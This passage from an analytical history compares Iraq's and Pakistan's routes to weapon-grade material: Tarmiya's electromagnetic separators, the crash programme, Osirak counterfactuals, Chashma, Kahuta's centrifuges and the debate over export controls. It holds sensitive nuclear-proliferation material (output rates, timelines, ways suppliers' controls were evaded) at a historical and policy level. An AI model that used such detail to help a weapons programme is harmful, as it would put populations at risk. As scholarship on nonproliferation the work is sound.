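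The design rate was almost 12 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. A goal quantity of 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent contains about 14 kilograms of uranium-235, which would have taken about 14 months to collect at the design rate and some 22 years at the November rate.

Several simplifications make the 22-year estimate too short. The calculation assumes that all seventy machines are in place from the start and that each performs as well as the eight did in their best month, and it ignores losses in later processing. It also assumes that the small separators, which Iraq had never run at Tarmiya, could finish enriching uranium that reached them at 4 percent, although they were designed to start from 18 percent. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that performance would never improve on the plant's first year. Iraqi officials said that the first group of machines had in practice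 become a research stage, and Albright expected Iraq to overcome the faults given enough time and money. The estimate therefore shows how poorly the machines worked in late 1990 and does not predict when Iraq would have had its uranium.

How far performance would have recovered matters a great deal:

| Assumed performance of the full plant | Weapon-grade uranium a year | Time to 15 kg |
|---|---|---|
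| Design figure | 13 kg | 1.2 years |
| Albright's projection for 1995 onwards | 10 kg | 1.5 years |
| Limited improvement (Albright's "few kilograms", taken here as 3) | 3 kg | 5 years |
| Rate of November 1990 | 0.7 kg | 22 years |

Iraq could not make up for such poor machines by building more of them, so its only practical way to raise output was to make the existing design work. To reach the design output at the November rate, it would have needed more than 1,300 large separators. If the iron required rose in proportion to the number of machines, that meant close to 200,000 tonnes, but by 1991 Iraq had obtained only about 5,600 tonnes for Tarmiya from European companies and its own foundry. Tarmiya was already short of trained staff with eight machines running. Iraq had nearly finished the buildings of a twin plant at Ash Sharqat but had put off equipping them, partly because it could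 not train people for two sites at once.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Albright estimates that Iraq's five enrichment methods together cost more than $1 billion. Davis and Kay estimate $2 to 3 billion for the Tarmiya complex alone and perhaps $5 to 10 billion for the whole nuclear programme, which they say employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. By their figures, Tarmiya cost roughly three or four times as much as the Osirak reactor, though the reactor's price excludes the reprocessing plant it would have needed.

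### When the uranium would have been ready

Davis and Kay estimated in a July 1992 article that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from enough material for a bomb. Counted from the bombing of January 1991, that would be between July 1992 and July 1993. Albright concluded that Iraq was highly unlikely to have had its first 15 kilograms before 1992 with low-enriched feed, or before mid-1993 with natural uranium.

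These dates are almost the same, but Davis and Kay offered theirs as an estimate of how close Iraq had come, while Albright considered his the earliest conceivable. He was assuming that the separators reached their design performance, and he thought the problems would probably have added at least a year or two.

Part of the early optimism came from a misunderstanding of the word "availability." Iraqi engineers told inspectors that the test machines had reached 35 percent availability, which the inspectors took to mean the share of time at full output. The engineers meant the share of each run that a machine spent collecting uranium, however little it collected, and they did not count the time between runs. Jaffar had also led the inspectors to believe that his team had solved many of the problems with starting and running the machines, but the monthly reports, which the inspectors seized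 in September 1991, showed that it had not.

In a later, fuller projection, Albright estimated that without the war Iraq would have had 14 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium by the end of 1994, ten from Tarmiya and four from centrifuges, and would have passed its goal quantity in 1995. With EMIS alone, on the same yearly figures, Iraq would have passed it around the middle of 1995. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, also thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

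The uranium supply determined how soon Iraq could have a weapon. Iraqi officials said that their work on the rest of the explosive device was about one year behind its 1991 target, and they expected a suitable missile in 1993. If they were right, both would have been ready before the uranium, and each month lost at Tarmiya would have delayed the weapon by about a month.

### Centrifuges and the crash programme

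Iraq later took up other enrichment methods besides EMIS. The diffusion team, led by Mahdi Ubeidy, had made little progress by 1987, and that August it moved to a new site and began working on centrifuges. Albright reports that Ubeidy and Jaffar were in personal conflict and that Ubeidy's group believed EMIS was moving too slowly. Iraq cancelled the diffusion work in 1989. By then it had begun studying chemical enrichment as another way to make low-enriched uranium for Tarmiya, but this work never got beyond the laboratory.

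The centrifuge team began with an American design from the 1930s and 1940s because useful information about it was in the open literature. Iraq had chosen EMIS for the same reason. The machine vibrated too much and used too much power, and the team never got it to separate uranium, but they learned enough from it to make use of a better one.

In August 1988 German experts brought drawings of more modern European centrifuges to Baghdad. Foreign companies supplied parts, tools and training, some of them without knowing the purpose. By the middle of 1990 Iraq was testing a modern centrifuge with uranium gas. It had gone back to a method that its evaluators had ruled out in 1981, mainly because outsiders were now providing what Iraq lacked.

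Iraq's declared aim was a plant of 1,000 centrifuges in 1994, making 10 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. The head of the programme told Albright that he did not expect to reach this before 1997 or 1998, which Albright thought too pessimistic given how much equipment was arriving before the war. In Albright's projection, centrifuges would have matched Tarmiya's output in 1995 and made 45 kilograms in 1997, compared with Tarmiya's 10. EMIS would then have supplied most of the material for a first weapon but little of the material produced later.

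The return to centrifuges also made Iraq dependent on foreign suppliers again. The embargo of August 1990 stopped deliveries of machine tools and components that Iraq could not yet make. A machine for producing rotors, the spinning part of a centrifuge, got only as far as Jordan. According to the institute's study, EMIS would also have needed more imports to expand, but most of the special copper for Tarmiya's magnets had already arrived.

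Later that August the government ordered a quicker route to a weapon. France and the Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with research reactors and HEU fuel, and the fuel remained in the country under safeguards. It had originally contained about 39.5 kilograms of HEU, enriched to an average of 84 percent. The crash programme, as inspectors later called it, was to extract this uranium, enrich part of it further and produce one explosive device within six months.

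Inspectors judged the deadline impossible. Several of them thought Iraq could have finished a device by the end of 1991, or perhaps by the middle of the year, if it had solved the remaining technical problems. Iraq had the extraction equipment ready when the bombing began on 17 January 1991, but it never recovered any of the uranium. Iraq's quickest way to a bomb in 1990 was still to use fuel that foreign governments had sold it under inspection. This would have been at least three years faster than waiting for Tarmiya, but anyone who checked the fuel would have seen that it was missing. Iraq said it had not considered diverting the fuel before it invaded Kuwait, but Albright reports strong suspicions that it had.

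### Measuring the delay against Osirak

How much time Iraq lost by turning to enrichment depends on when Osirak would have produced enough plutonium. Iraqi scientists calculated in 1979 that the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice the Iraqi figure, and Israeli estimates about four times. To make 8 kilograms, the amount around which the IAEA plans its inspections, Iraq would have needed at least four years by its own estimate, about two by the French and about one by the Israeli.

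If Iraq had begun to divert plutonium at the start of 1982, it would have had enough for a bomb between 1983 and 1986. In that case, the loss of the reactor delayed Iraq by nine to twelve years, based on Albright's projected date of 1995.

This baseline is hard to defend because it leaves out the outside monitoring of the reactor. Ramberg describes regular IAEA inspections, cameras around the reactor core, and French managers who were to stay through 1989. France had also promised to withhold fuel if it found evidence of misuse. The CIA, in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), called the airstrike a significant setback, but Ramberg quotes the same assessment as judging that Iraq could hardly have bred plutonium around the core without either the IAEA or the French noticing. American documents that the National Security Archive released in 2021 strongly suggest that the European builders had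 already contained Iraq's ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, adds that the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium for a weapon.

Reprocessing was another obstacle. Iraq's only facility for separating plutonium was a laboratory that extracted about 5 grams in total, and inspectors found no sign of a larger plant. Iraq might have built one if it had had a working reactor, but that would also have taken time.

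A more cautious baseline assumes that Iraq would have waited until the French managers left. If it had begun to divert plutonium in 1990, it would have had 8 kilograms between 1991 and 1994, which means the switch to enrichment delayed it by one to four years. The same range is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by the suppliers' refusal rather than by the bombing. Osirak had taken about five years to go from contract to near completion. If France had agreed at the end of 1984 to rebuild it, and had worked at the same pace, Iraq would have had a reactor around the end of 1989. Inspectors would have monitored that reactor too, so the refusal may have caused a shorter delay.

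The attack may also have brought an Iraqi weapon closer. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that the bombing forced Iraq on to a harder and slower technical route, but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She describes the earlier effort as in "drift", with little political direction and no large facilities free of inspection. If Iraq had drifted on through the 1980s, it would have had no bomb material in 1995, and the calendar delay from losing Osirak would be negative.

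Ramberg, however, cites records of private meetings between 1978 and 1981 in which Saddam repeatedly told his aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. A leader who wanted them that much might have found another reason to start a weapons program. Whether there was a delay of one to four years or none depends on what Saddam would have done without the attack, which historians can only guess.

### Management and secrecy

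Iraq might have been slow with any method. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation is that dictators like Saddam weaken the institutions around them to keep power, and then lack the means to plan and check a complicated technical project. Competing agencies blamed one another for each problem, and scientists spent days in meetings arguing over who had caused the delays. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody told him.

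When they could no longer hide the delays, they blamed an agency led by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil. This backfired when Saddam put Kamil in charge of the weapons programme. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who caused delays on purpose, but never carried out the threat. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme began to make some progress after the reorganisation.

These failures weaken the case against EMIS as a method. The United States had used the same principle to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb with 1940s technology. In Iraq, diffusion did worse than EMIS under the same government.

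Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the programme had avoided foreign assistance because the risk of discovery far outweighed the technical benefit, according to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997). The EMIS team bought much of its equipment abroad, but it had no foreign experts comparable to the Germans who helped with centrifuges. Kamil ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help, and the centrifuge team went from its first German drawings to a working test machine in about two years, while the EMIS team had needed more than four to separate any uranium.

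The comparison is a little unfair to EMIS, because the centrifuge team received drawings of machines that already worked and had yet to face the problems of running a plant. But it does suggest that some of the years Iraq lost on EMIS were due to its own secrecy. Using foreign experts openly might have saved part of that time, though it would have risked revealing a programme that nobody outside Iraq had noticed.

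## Pakistan's turn from plutonium to enriched uranium

Pakistan's problem was roughly the reverse of Iraq's. It had a working power reactor whose used fuel contained plutonium, but no plant to extract it. France agreed to sell Pakistan a plant and then withdrew, and Pakistan's first weapons used enriched uranium instead. Pakistan pursued both materials for several years, so testing the usual account of the switch requires tracing each one separately. MERIP's *Pakistan's Nuclear Fix* (1986) outlines that account, in which an international embargo stifled the reprocessing project and the government took up enrichment as a second method.

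### The plant at Chashma

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto came to power in 1971, after India defeated Pakistan in a war that split the country in two. Less than two months later, in 1972, he told a meeting of leading scientists that Pakistan would develop atomic weapons, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984). He put Munir Ahmad Khan, a reactor engineer from the IAEA, in charge of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. The country's only power reactor, a Canadian heavy-water model at Karachi, was ready that same year.

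Pakistan and France began talks on a reprocessing plant in 1973. Dar, in *Franco-Pakistan Nuclear Deal (1976)*, lists a first contract in March of that year, a second on 18 October 1974 and a three-way safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 18 March 1976. A French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), was to design the plant at Chashma, on the Indus, supply some of the hardware and help start it up. Spector puts the price at about $60 million, while Dar reports that Bhutto announced a plant worth $150 million in February 1976.

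Chashma was to reprocess 100 tonnes of used fuel a year, more than five times what the Karachi reactor produced. At full capacity it could have extracted perhaps 150 kilograms of plutonium a year, but the reactor made only about 24 in normal operation, which Spector counts as enough for three or four weapons. The reactor therefore limited how much plutonium Pakistan could get, and the plant's spare capacity would only have let Pakistan extract it faster. Less than 7 tonnes of the reactor's used fuel would have contained 8 kilograms of plutonium, the measure used above for Osirak. Chashma could have processed that much fuel in under four weeks at full capacity.

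Pakistan defended the size of the plant by announcing that it would build a nuclear power station every two years from 1980 to the end of the century. By 1984 it had built none. The CIA offered another explanation in an April 1978 study, where it judged the plant about the right size for the Karachi reactor if operators ran the reactor to make as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible, according to the National Security Archive's *Nationalistic Pakistani Officials Insisted That Their Country had an "Unfettered Right"* (2010), a collection of declassified American documents.

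Under its agreement with France, Pakistan promised not to use the Chashma reprocessing plant, its equipment or its plutonium for any explosive device, and the IAEA was to inspect the plant. Safeguards would also cover any other reprocessing plant that Pakistan built over the next twenty years using the same basic process. Dar adds that France had the final say on which later installations counted as derived from French information. To use plutonium from Chashma in a bomb, Pakistan would therefore have had to break the agreement while the plant was under inspection.

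### How France withdrew

The American government at first seemed ready to accept these terms, and voted for the safeguards agreement at the IAEA in February 1976, but Congress passed the Symington amendment, under which Pakistan would lose American aid if the sale went through. In August Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, offered Bhutto a hundred attack aircraft if he gave up the plant. Bhutto refused, and so did the French prime minister, Jacques Chirac, when Kissinger asked him to cancel the sale.

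Chirac resigned soon afterwards and President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing took over nuclear export policy. In December 1976 France announced that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though it exempted the contract with Pakistan. According to Spector, France still planned in the spring of 1977 to ship the machine that cuts up used fuel, and began to stall only in June, after American officials had shown it new evidence of Pakistan's intentions. That account is hard to reconcile with Stewart's date of March 1977 for the French decision. France may have warned Pakistan before stopping work on the order.

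France then proposed altering the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium unsuitable for weapons. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in July 1977, rejected the change, and the French took his refusal as proof that he wanted a bomb. US officials learned at the end of May 1978 that Giscard had decided against the sale, and Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

Even then the break was not complete. Two weeks later American diplomats were still seeking an official French assurance that the deal was off, as the State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978) records. In November a French official told them that the decision was firm, but that two French technicians remained at the site, one of whom was keeping Paris informed. The official had evidence that Pakistan would try to finish the plant alone. According to the cable that reports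 the conversation, the State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978), finishing it alone would take much longer, and Pakistan might be unable to develop the sensitive technology. SGN's staff kept helping with parts of the construction until late 1979, by Spector's account, and several French suppliers kept filling Pakistani orders. Pakistan had most of the blueprints but made little progress with them.

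### The Karachi reactor's fuel

Canada had cut Pakistan off sooner and more completely. On 23 December 1976 it ended all nuclear cooperation, including supplies of fuel and spare parts for the Karachi reactor, because Pakistan would not accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. Pakistan responded by making the fuel itself, and announced in September 1980 that it had completed a fuel plant. Spector thought Pakistan was unlikely to have done this without a good deal of foreign help.

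Pakistan meant to make the same fuel domestically. At first, the plant reportedly made only trivial amounts, and the reactor ran only intermittently until September 1982.

Inspectors lost their simplest check on the only plutonium in the country when Canada's refusal to supply fuel led Pakistan to make its own. As long as Canada supplied every fuel element, the IAEA could count the fresh fuel, the used fuel and the fuel in the reactor, and check that the total matched the deliveries. Pakistan refused to let inspectors into its new fuel plant, so it could in principle put undeclared fuel into the reactor and take it out again. In October 1981 the agency's director general told its board that he could no longer certify that nothing had gone missing, the first such finding in the agency's history. The agency was not satisfied with its arrangements at Karachi again until March 1983. Spector doubts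 that Pakistan could have diverted enough plutonium in that time for more than one or two devices, if it diverted any.

### The centrifuge programme

From 1972 to 1975, A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for an engineering firm whose parent company was helping to build Urenco's plant at Almelo. He gained access there to secret technical data and detailed equipment lists. In September 1974, one month before Pakistan signed its detailed contract with SGN, he wrote to Bhutto and offered his help.

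Pakistani accounts differ on how much A. Q. Khan contributed. Mansoor Ahmed, who had access to Munir Khan's personal papers, argues that the Atomic Energy Commission had already picked the centrifuge as the most promising method before A. Q. Khan's letter arrived. According to a review of Ahmed's *Pakistan's Pathway to the Bomb* (2022), Bhutto authorised the commission to set up a centrifuge laboratory in February 1975, and A. Q. Khan's information mainly gave the engineers confidence and a list of what to buy.

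Ahmed has a stake in this because he is Munir Khan's nephew, as Fair (2023) notes in a review of the same book, and he got many of his interviews through that connection. Feroz Khan (2012), who wrote the other large Pakistani history, *Eating Grass*, is a former director in the secretariat that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and the secretariat vetted his interview questions. He warns that members of the commission and of A. Q. Khan's laboratory, which were bitter rivals, have played up their own successes. He also thanks Ahmed for years of research on *Eating Grass*, so the two histories are less independent than they look.

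Both sides of the dispute can agree on the main events. Pakistani officials were using A. Q. Khan's information to buy components before he left the Netherlands. In 1976 he took charge of the laboratories at Kahuta, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018). Pakistan built a pilot plant at Sihala, near Islamabad, and an industrial plant with thousands of centrifuges at Kahuta.

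A participant recalls in Arab News' *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment* that, to save time, engineers made the first prototypes, set up the pilot plant, bought equipment and planned the main plant in parallel, though these steps would normally follow one another. Iraq took a similar risk at Tarmiya and fell behind schedule. Pakistan was more likely to succeed because its centrifuges followed a design that other engineers had already made to work. Even so, it lacked some of the Dutch solutions for keeping the centrifuges stable and had to find its own.

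The equipment came largely from Western Europe, and Spector reports that some governments knew of sales of items that no export-control list yet covered. Other purchases evaded the controls. The West German government said that a firm had illegally exported a plant for making uranium gas, under an order signed in 1977. Much of the buying was over by the time suppliers began to coordinate against the project. In January 1979 American intelligence judged that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work.

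### What London and Washington noticed

The inverter inquiries of 1976 gave British officials their first hints of the enrichment project, as Craig describes in *An end to the first 'easy' phase*. American analysts did not notice the project until 1978. They had considered secret centrifuge plants in a general estimate in August 1974, but thought it "highly unlikely" that a country could build one without their noticing. They assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium and, by some accounts, also doubted that it was capable of enrichment. Craig notes in *We do find this statement of intentions to be disquieting* that British officials had been warning them since the late 1960s that centrifuges could spread.

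The Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan in September 1977 over the French contract. On 2 October 1978, when the Chashma project appeared to be over, the secretary of state told Pakistan that aid could resume. Four days later Joseph Nye, a senior colleague, told a leading senator of signs that Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges. In November Britain asked other suppliers to withhold enrichment equipment. The United States made an accompanying request, the first of about 300 over three years according to the National Security Archive, but aimed it at Pakistan's efforts to finish Chashma.

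The United States cut off aid again in April 1979, this time because of the enrichment plant at Kahuta. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, the American government decided it needed Pakistan's cooperation more than it needed to stop the plant. From then on it mainly insisted that Pakistan not test a bomb.

### When the uranium was ready

The date when Pakistan first produced low-enriched uranium is uncertain. If Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, as Stewart says, it could have made test quantities from about then. In January 1979, American analysts thought the plant itself might produce enriched uranium by 1982.

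The National Security Archive, citing a later book by Albright, says that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983. During the next two years, Pakistan carried out "cold tests", which set off a device without its nuclear material to check that the components work. Spector, writing in 1984, was more cautious and expected Pakistan to have all the necessary elements "shortly".

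A. Q. Khan's account would complicate these dates. In a purported 2004 letter to his wife, he wrote that China had given Pakistan a weapon design and 50 kilograms of enriched uranium. He said that Pakistan stored the uranium until 1985, offered to return it once it could make its own, and was told to keep it, and that his laboratory then used it for two weapons. If that is true, Pakistan had bomb material in reserve before the Kahuta enrichment plant had supplied enough, and may not have needed the plant for its first weapon. But Khan had a motive to make the claim, because he wanted to show that others had shared in the trade for which he was blamed.

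Most of these accounts indicate that Pakistan first produced its own weapon-grade uranium and successfully cold-tested a device between 1983 and 1985. Proof came much later, from nuclear tests. The museum's history reports that China tested a Pakistani bomb in 1990, and Pakistan held its own first tests in May 1998.

Those dates give a standard for the forecasts that Western governments made at the time:

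| Forecast | What officials expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, August 1974 | No weapon before 1980, and only with extensive foreign help | Correct on both points |
| United States, December 1975 | A plutonium weapon as early as 1978, given a reprocessing plant | No reprocessing plant and no weapon by then |
| CIA, April 1978 | Even a crude device probably "many years away", perhaps a decade or longer | HEU for a weapon in five to seven years |
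| Britain, 1978 | Material for one device by 1981 at the earliest | HEU two to four years later than that |
| United States, early 1979 | Plutonium for one device by 1982; HEU for a test by 1983, more likely 1984 | HEU about on time, no plutonium |

The CIA study of April 1978 was the least accurate, although Pakistan had by then been working on centrifuges for more than three years. It predicted that if the French deal collapsed, Pakistan's chances of any explosive programme would "sharply diminish", because a crude home-made reprocessing plant could take five years. This was a reasonable conclusion from the assumption that plutonium was the only route. Nine months later, analysts who knew about Kahuta predicted almost exactly when Pakistan would have enriched uranium. Their plutonium forecast for 1982 was wrong, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it would be to get fuel out from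 under safeguards.

According to a summary of *Page 135 from FCO 372113*, a paper in the Foreign Office files, British officials estimated that the project needed four to five years and that 10,000 centrifuges could produce 50 kilograms of HEU a year. They acknowledged that they did not know whether Pakistan had a way to make uranium gas. Pakistan had already ordered the West German plant to make it.

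### Whether the refusal caused the switch

The French withdrawal came too late to have started the centrifuge project, since Khan's offer, the SGN contract and the centrifuge laboratory all fall within six months in 1974 and 1975. The museum's history reverses the order. It describes the Canadian and French withdrawals, says that a plutonium bomb then seemed distant, and presents Khan's return in December 1974 as the turning point. (Spector says Khan left his Dutch job in 1975.) Ahmed's dates favour his uncle's organisation, but Spector also described the overlap between the French contract and the centrifuge work in 1984, without access to Pakistani papers.

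There is some evidence that Pakistan expected the refusals. In 1975 Munir Khan ordered his buyers to stockpile everything the centrifuge project needed within two years, because he saw suppliers tightening their controls after India's May 1974 test. But the project had already started, so the order explains why Pakistan hurried better than it explains why Pakistan chose enrichment. India's test and the chance arrival of A. Q. Khan's information seem sufficient to explain that choice.

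Without the stolen designs, Pakistan's enrichment program might have been much slower or might have failed, though Ahmed would dispute how much slower. Iraq's evaluators had feared the same problems when they ruled out centrifuges in 1981. A state refused one technology can switch only if it can obtain another, and a security failure in the Netherlands had given Pakistan access to centrifuge designs.

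Chashma's importance to the bomb is also disputed. Ahmed maintains that Pakistan wanted the plant mainly to acquire technology and build up a civilian industry, and never meant to divert plutonium from it. On his account, the weapons plutonium was to come from New Labs, a smaller, secret reprocessing plant near Rawalpindi that Pakistan began in 1974 and kept outside safeguards. The long negotiations with France were useful because they provided design knowledge and cover for early purchases. This account fits the fact that SGN and a Belgian firm also worked on New Labs. It also fits Bhutto's hint before 1975 that he might postpone Chashma if the United States lifted an arms embargo, which would be odd if his whole plan depended on the plant.

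Bhutto's own account, written in his death cell in 1978, was that Pakistan had been on the threshold of "full nuclear capability" and had needed only the reprocessing plant. He did not mention centrifuges there. He may have been protecting a secret, or presenting himself as the man who had nearly succeeded. But he had promised a bomb in 1972 and then bought a plant five times too large for his reactor, so it is hard to believe he had no thought of using the plant.

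The French withdrawal changed the balance between Pakistan's plutonium and enrichment projects. Pakistan declared in September 1979 that it would build the Chashma plant on its own, but effectively abandoned it in 1980. Two of Zia's advisers used the failure to discredit the plutonium route and tried unsuccessfully to remove Munir Khan. Enrichment became the main route because it was the one making progress. This was substitution only in a weak sense, since the two projects were already running in parallel when the refusal removed one of them.

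### How much time Pakistan lost

A programme with two routes is as fast as the quicker one:

date of first material = the earlier of the plutonium date and the uranium date

Losing the Chashma reprocessing plant could have delayed Pakistan's first weapon only if the plant's plutonium would have been ready before Kahuta's enriched uranium, which was ready in 1983 to 1985. That depends on when the French would have finished the plant and what Pakistan would have done next.

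The American estimate of December 1975 implies the longest delay, five to seven years, if Pakistan could have had a plutonium weapon in 1978. But 1978 was the analysts' earliest technically feasible date, and Pakistan could not have met it even with France's willing cooperation, because the machine for the first stage of reprocessing was still in France in the middle of 1977. A fairer guess might allow five years from the safeguards agreement of March 1976, the time the CIA thought Pakistan would need to build a crude plant of its own. Chashma would then have opened in 1981, and the material for a first weapon could have followed within weeks, because used fuel had been piling up at Karachi since the early 1970s.

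| Source of plutonium | Plutonium ready | Pakistan's uranium came |
|---|---|---|
| Chashma, American estimate of 1975 | 1978 | 5 to 7 years later |
| Chashma, finished in five years, safeguards broken | 1981 | 2 to 4 years later |
| Chashma, safeguards kept | never for weapons | no delay |
| Home-built reactor begun in 1974, at the pace of Khushab | 1986 | 1 to 3 years earlier |

The second row assumes that Pakistan would have broken its agreement with France and the IAEA as soon as it could. The breach would have been public, because inspectors had counted the fuel at Karachi. India's prime minister told the American ambassador in 1979 that if Pakistan was ready to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it". A cautious government might have waited for a good moment, or until it had enough plutonium for several weapons, and each year of waiting would shorten the delay by a year. Two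 to four years is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

The last row assumes that Pakistan had neither foreign help on plutonium nor centrifuges. It would then have needed to build its own reactor, because all the plutonium from the Karachi reactor was under safeguards. Munir Khan had planned a home-built production reactor in 1972. Work on it began at Khushab in 1986 and ended by 1998. If Pakistan had started in 1974 and taken the same twelve years, it would have had a reactor in 1986 and plutonium some time after that. Enrichment saved a year or more compared with this baseline.

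Twelve years is an unreliable measure, however. Suppliers had tightened their controls by 1986, which would have slowed the work. Pakistan also had its uranium by then and was in less of a hurry, whereas in the 1970s it might have given the reactor more money and engineers. The delay at New Labs suggests that the domestic route was slow anyway. American intelligence thought in 1980 that the plant was nearly complete and might start in 1981, but it was still idle in mid-1984.

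That idleness was partly political. By April 1982 the Reagan administration had warned Pakistan that any reprocessing would put its new American aid at risk. Since both of Pakistan's reactors were under safeguards, reprocessing would have shown at once that it had broken an agreement. Enriching uranium at Kahuta violated no agreement, because Pakistan had made no commitments covering the plant.

### Plutonium delayed and enrichment overlooked

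The best argument for the French refusal is that it kept Pakistan from getting a large supply of plutonium. With the French plant at Chashma and the Karachi reactor, Pakistan might have had up to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year from the early 1980s, in addition to its uranium. Instead, its first production reactor was not ready until 1998, some seventeen years after the date assumed here for Chashma. Suppliers' refusals, American threats and Pakistan's own priorities all contributed to the delay.

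The refusal also meant that foreign governments would have had more time to react if they discovered a diversion. New Labs, designed for 10 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, would have needed five to ten months to separate what Chashma could have separated in four weeks.

Critics can counter that the refusal pushed Pakistan from a plant with inspectors and French engineers to one at Kahuta with neither. Kahuta was harder to see, and nobody had the right to inspect it. Zia told the American ambassador in January 1979 that experts could visit any site they liked, but his officials then withdrew the offer.

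The dates weaken this objection. Pakistan was already building its secret enrichment programme while France was still selling it the Chashma reprocessing plant, and it would probably have ended up with both if Chashma had been completed. The French withdrawal may have brought more money and attention to the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but it did not cause Pakistan to pursue enrichment in secret.

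The campaign against Chashma did more harm by keeping Washington focused on reprocessing while Pakistan did most of its buying for the centrifuges. Each success against the plant looked like progress in stopping the bomb, and in October 1977 the American ambassador in Islamabad proposed restoring aid because the United States had "virtually achieved" its objective of stopping the French plant. If analysts had been less sure that plutonium was the only route, the British discoveries of 1976 might have led them to look for another while tighter controls could still have slowed it.

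## Lower-grade materials and simpler machines

A buyer that cannot get the best version of an item may accept a worse one and keep the rest of its plan. Iraq's electromagnetic programme did this with several components, two of which show how much the effects of lower quality can vary.

The collectors in Iraq's separators needed a lot of graphite. Suppliers controlled reactor-grade graphite, so Iraq bought the next grade down, according to the case study on exportcontrols.info. In 1988 it also tried to make its own, but the results were poor, and it gave up the following year because it could easily buy graphite abroad. The lower grade was probably little disadvantage to Iraq. A reactor needs very pure graphite because impurities absorb neutrons, whereas graphite in a collector only has to catch uranium.

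Power supplies were a harder problem. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500, but Iraq bought only about 40 for its large separators because it feared that bigger orders would expose the programme. Its engineers copied imported models instead, using simpler parts where the originals were hard to get. Most of the parts still came from abroad. Electromagnetic separators need a steady voltage, so worse power supplies could have reduced their output, but the machines at Tarmiya had so many other faults that it is hard to tell whether the simpler parts made any difference.

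Iraq was using lower-grade parts in the same machine design. A programme can also accept a less capable machine, and the gas centrifuge is the example analysts argue about most.

### Kemp's argument about the basic centrifuge

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department on proliferation, thinks export controls can no longer keep centrifuges from a state that wants them. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that suppliers could control.

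Kemp reasons that building a centrifuge took the best engineering and manufacturing tools available in the 1950s, when the United States set its policy. Those tools have since become ordinary, while a first weapon requires no more advanced a centrifuge than it did then. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

A state that cannot get the materials for a modern centrifuge can still build an older kind and accept its low output. Low output matters less to a weapons programme than to a power company, because a first weapon takes little enrichment by commercial standards. Wood, Glaser and Kemp note in Physics Today (2008) that a plant built to fuel a single commercial reactor could make HEU for dozens of weapons a year. A plant for one weapon a year can therefore be small, which also makes it hard to find. Kemp concludes that governments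 should pay more attention to why states want weapons, whether for security or for status, because they can't count on denying those states the technology.

Kemp does not want to abolish export controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on his article, he accepts that they limit the spread of better centrifuges and help to block routes that do not use centrifuges. In the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, adds Kemp's concession that controls force a state to develop the machines at home and spend time fixing whatever goes wrong. Kemp therefore grants that denial causes both calendar delay and efficiency loss, and disputes only that it can stop a government that keeps trying.

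On his account, the one remaining difficulty for a state is knowing how to run a research programme. He says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions, and thinks that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse. If he is right, a refusal to sell does most harm to badly managed programmes. That fits Iraq, where rival agencies spent their time blaming one another, but it does not show how much of the delay the refusal caused.

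### What the secret studies said

Kemp supports his argument with American and British studies that were secret when officials wrote them. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, a collection of declassified papers from the 1950s and 1960s, describes several documents of this kind. The Union Carbide report of February 1960, some of whose estimates appeared above, sorted countries into three classes and estimated how long each would need to enrich uranium for weapons with centrifuges:

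| Class of country | Examples given | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | about 5 years |
| Limited industry | Israel, Brazil | about 6.5 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | about 8 years, with help from a highly industrial country |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is only three years, which supports Kemp. But the analysts did not think that the least industrial countries could manage alone or easily keep a plant completely secret. The estimates were also speculative. The analysts knew of nobody who had yet run even two centrifuges connected together, and a plant needs a large number linked in a group called a cascade.

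Kemp can reply that poor countries have far more industry now than in 1960. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, reports an estimate that about 110 states have some ability to make the dual-use parts found in nuclear facilities. That ability may be slight in many of them, but the number would surely have been much lower in 1960.

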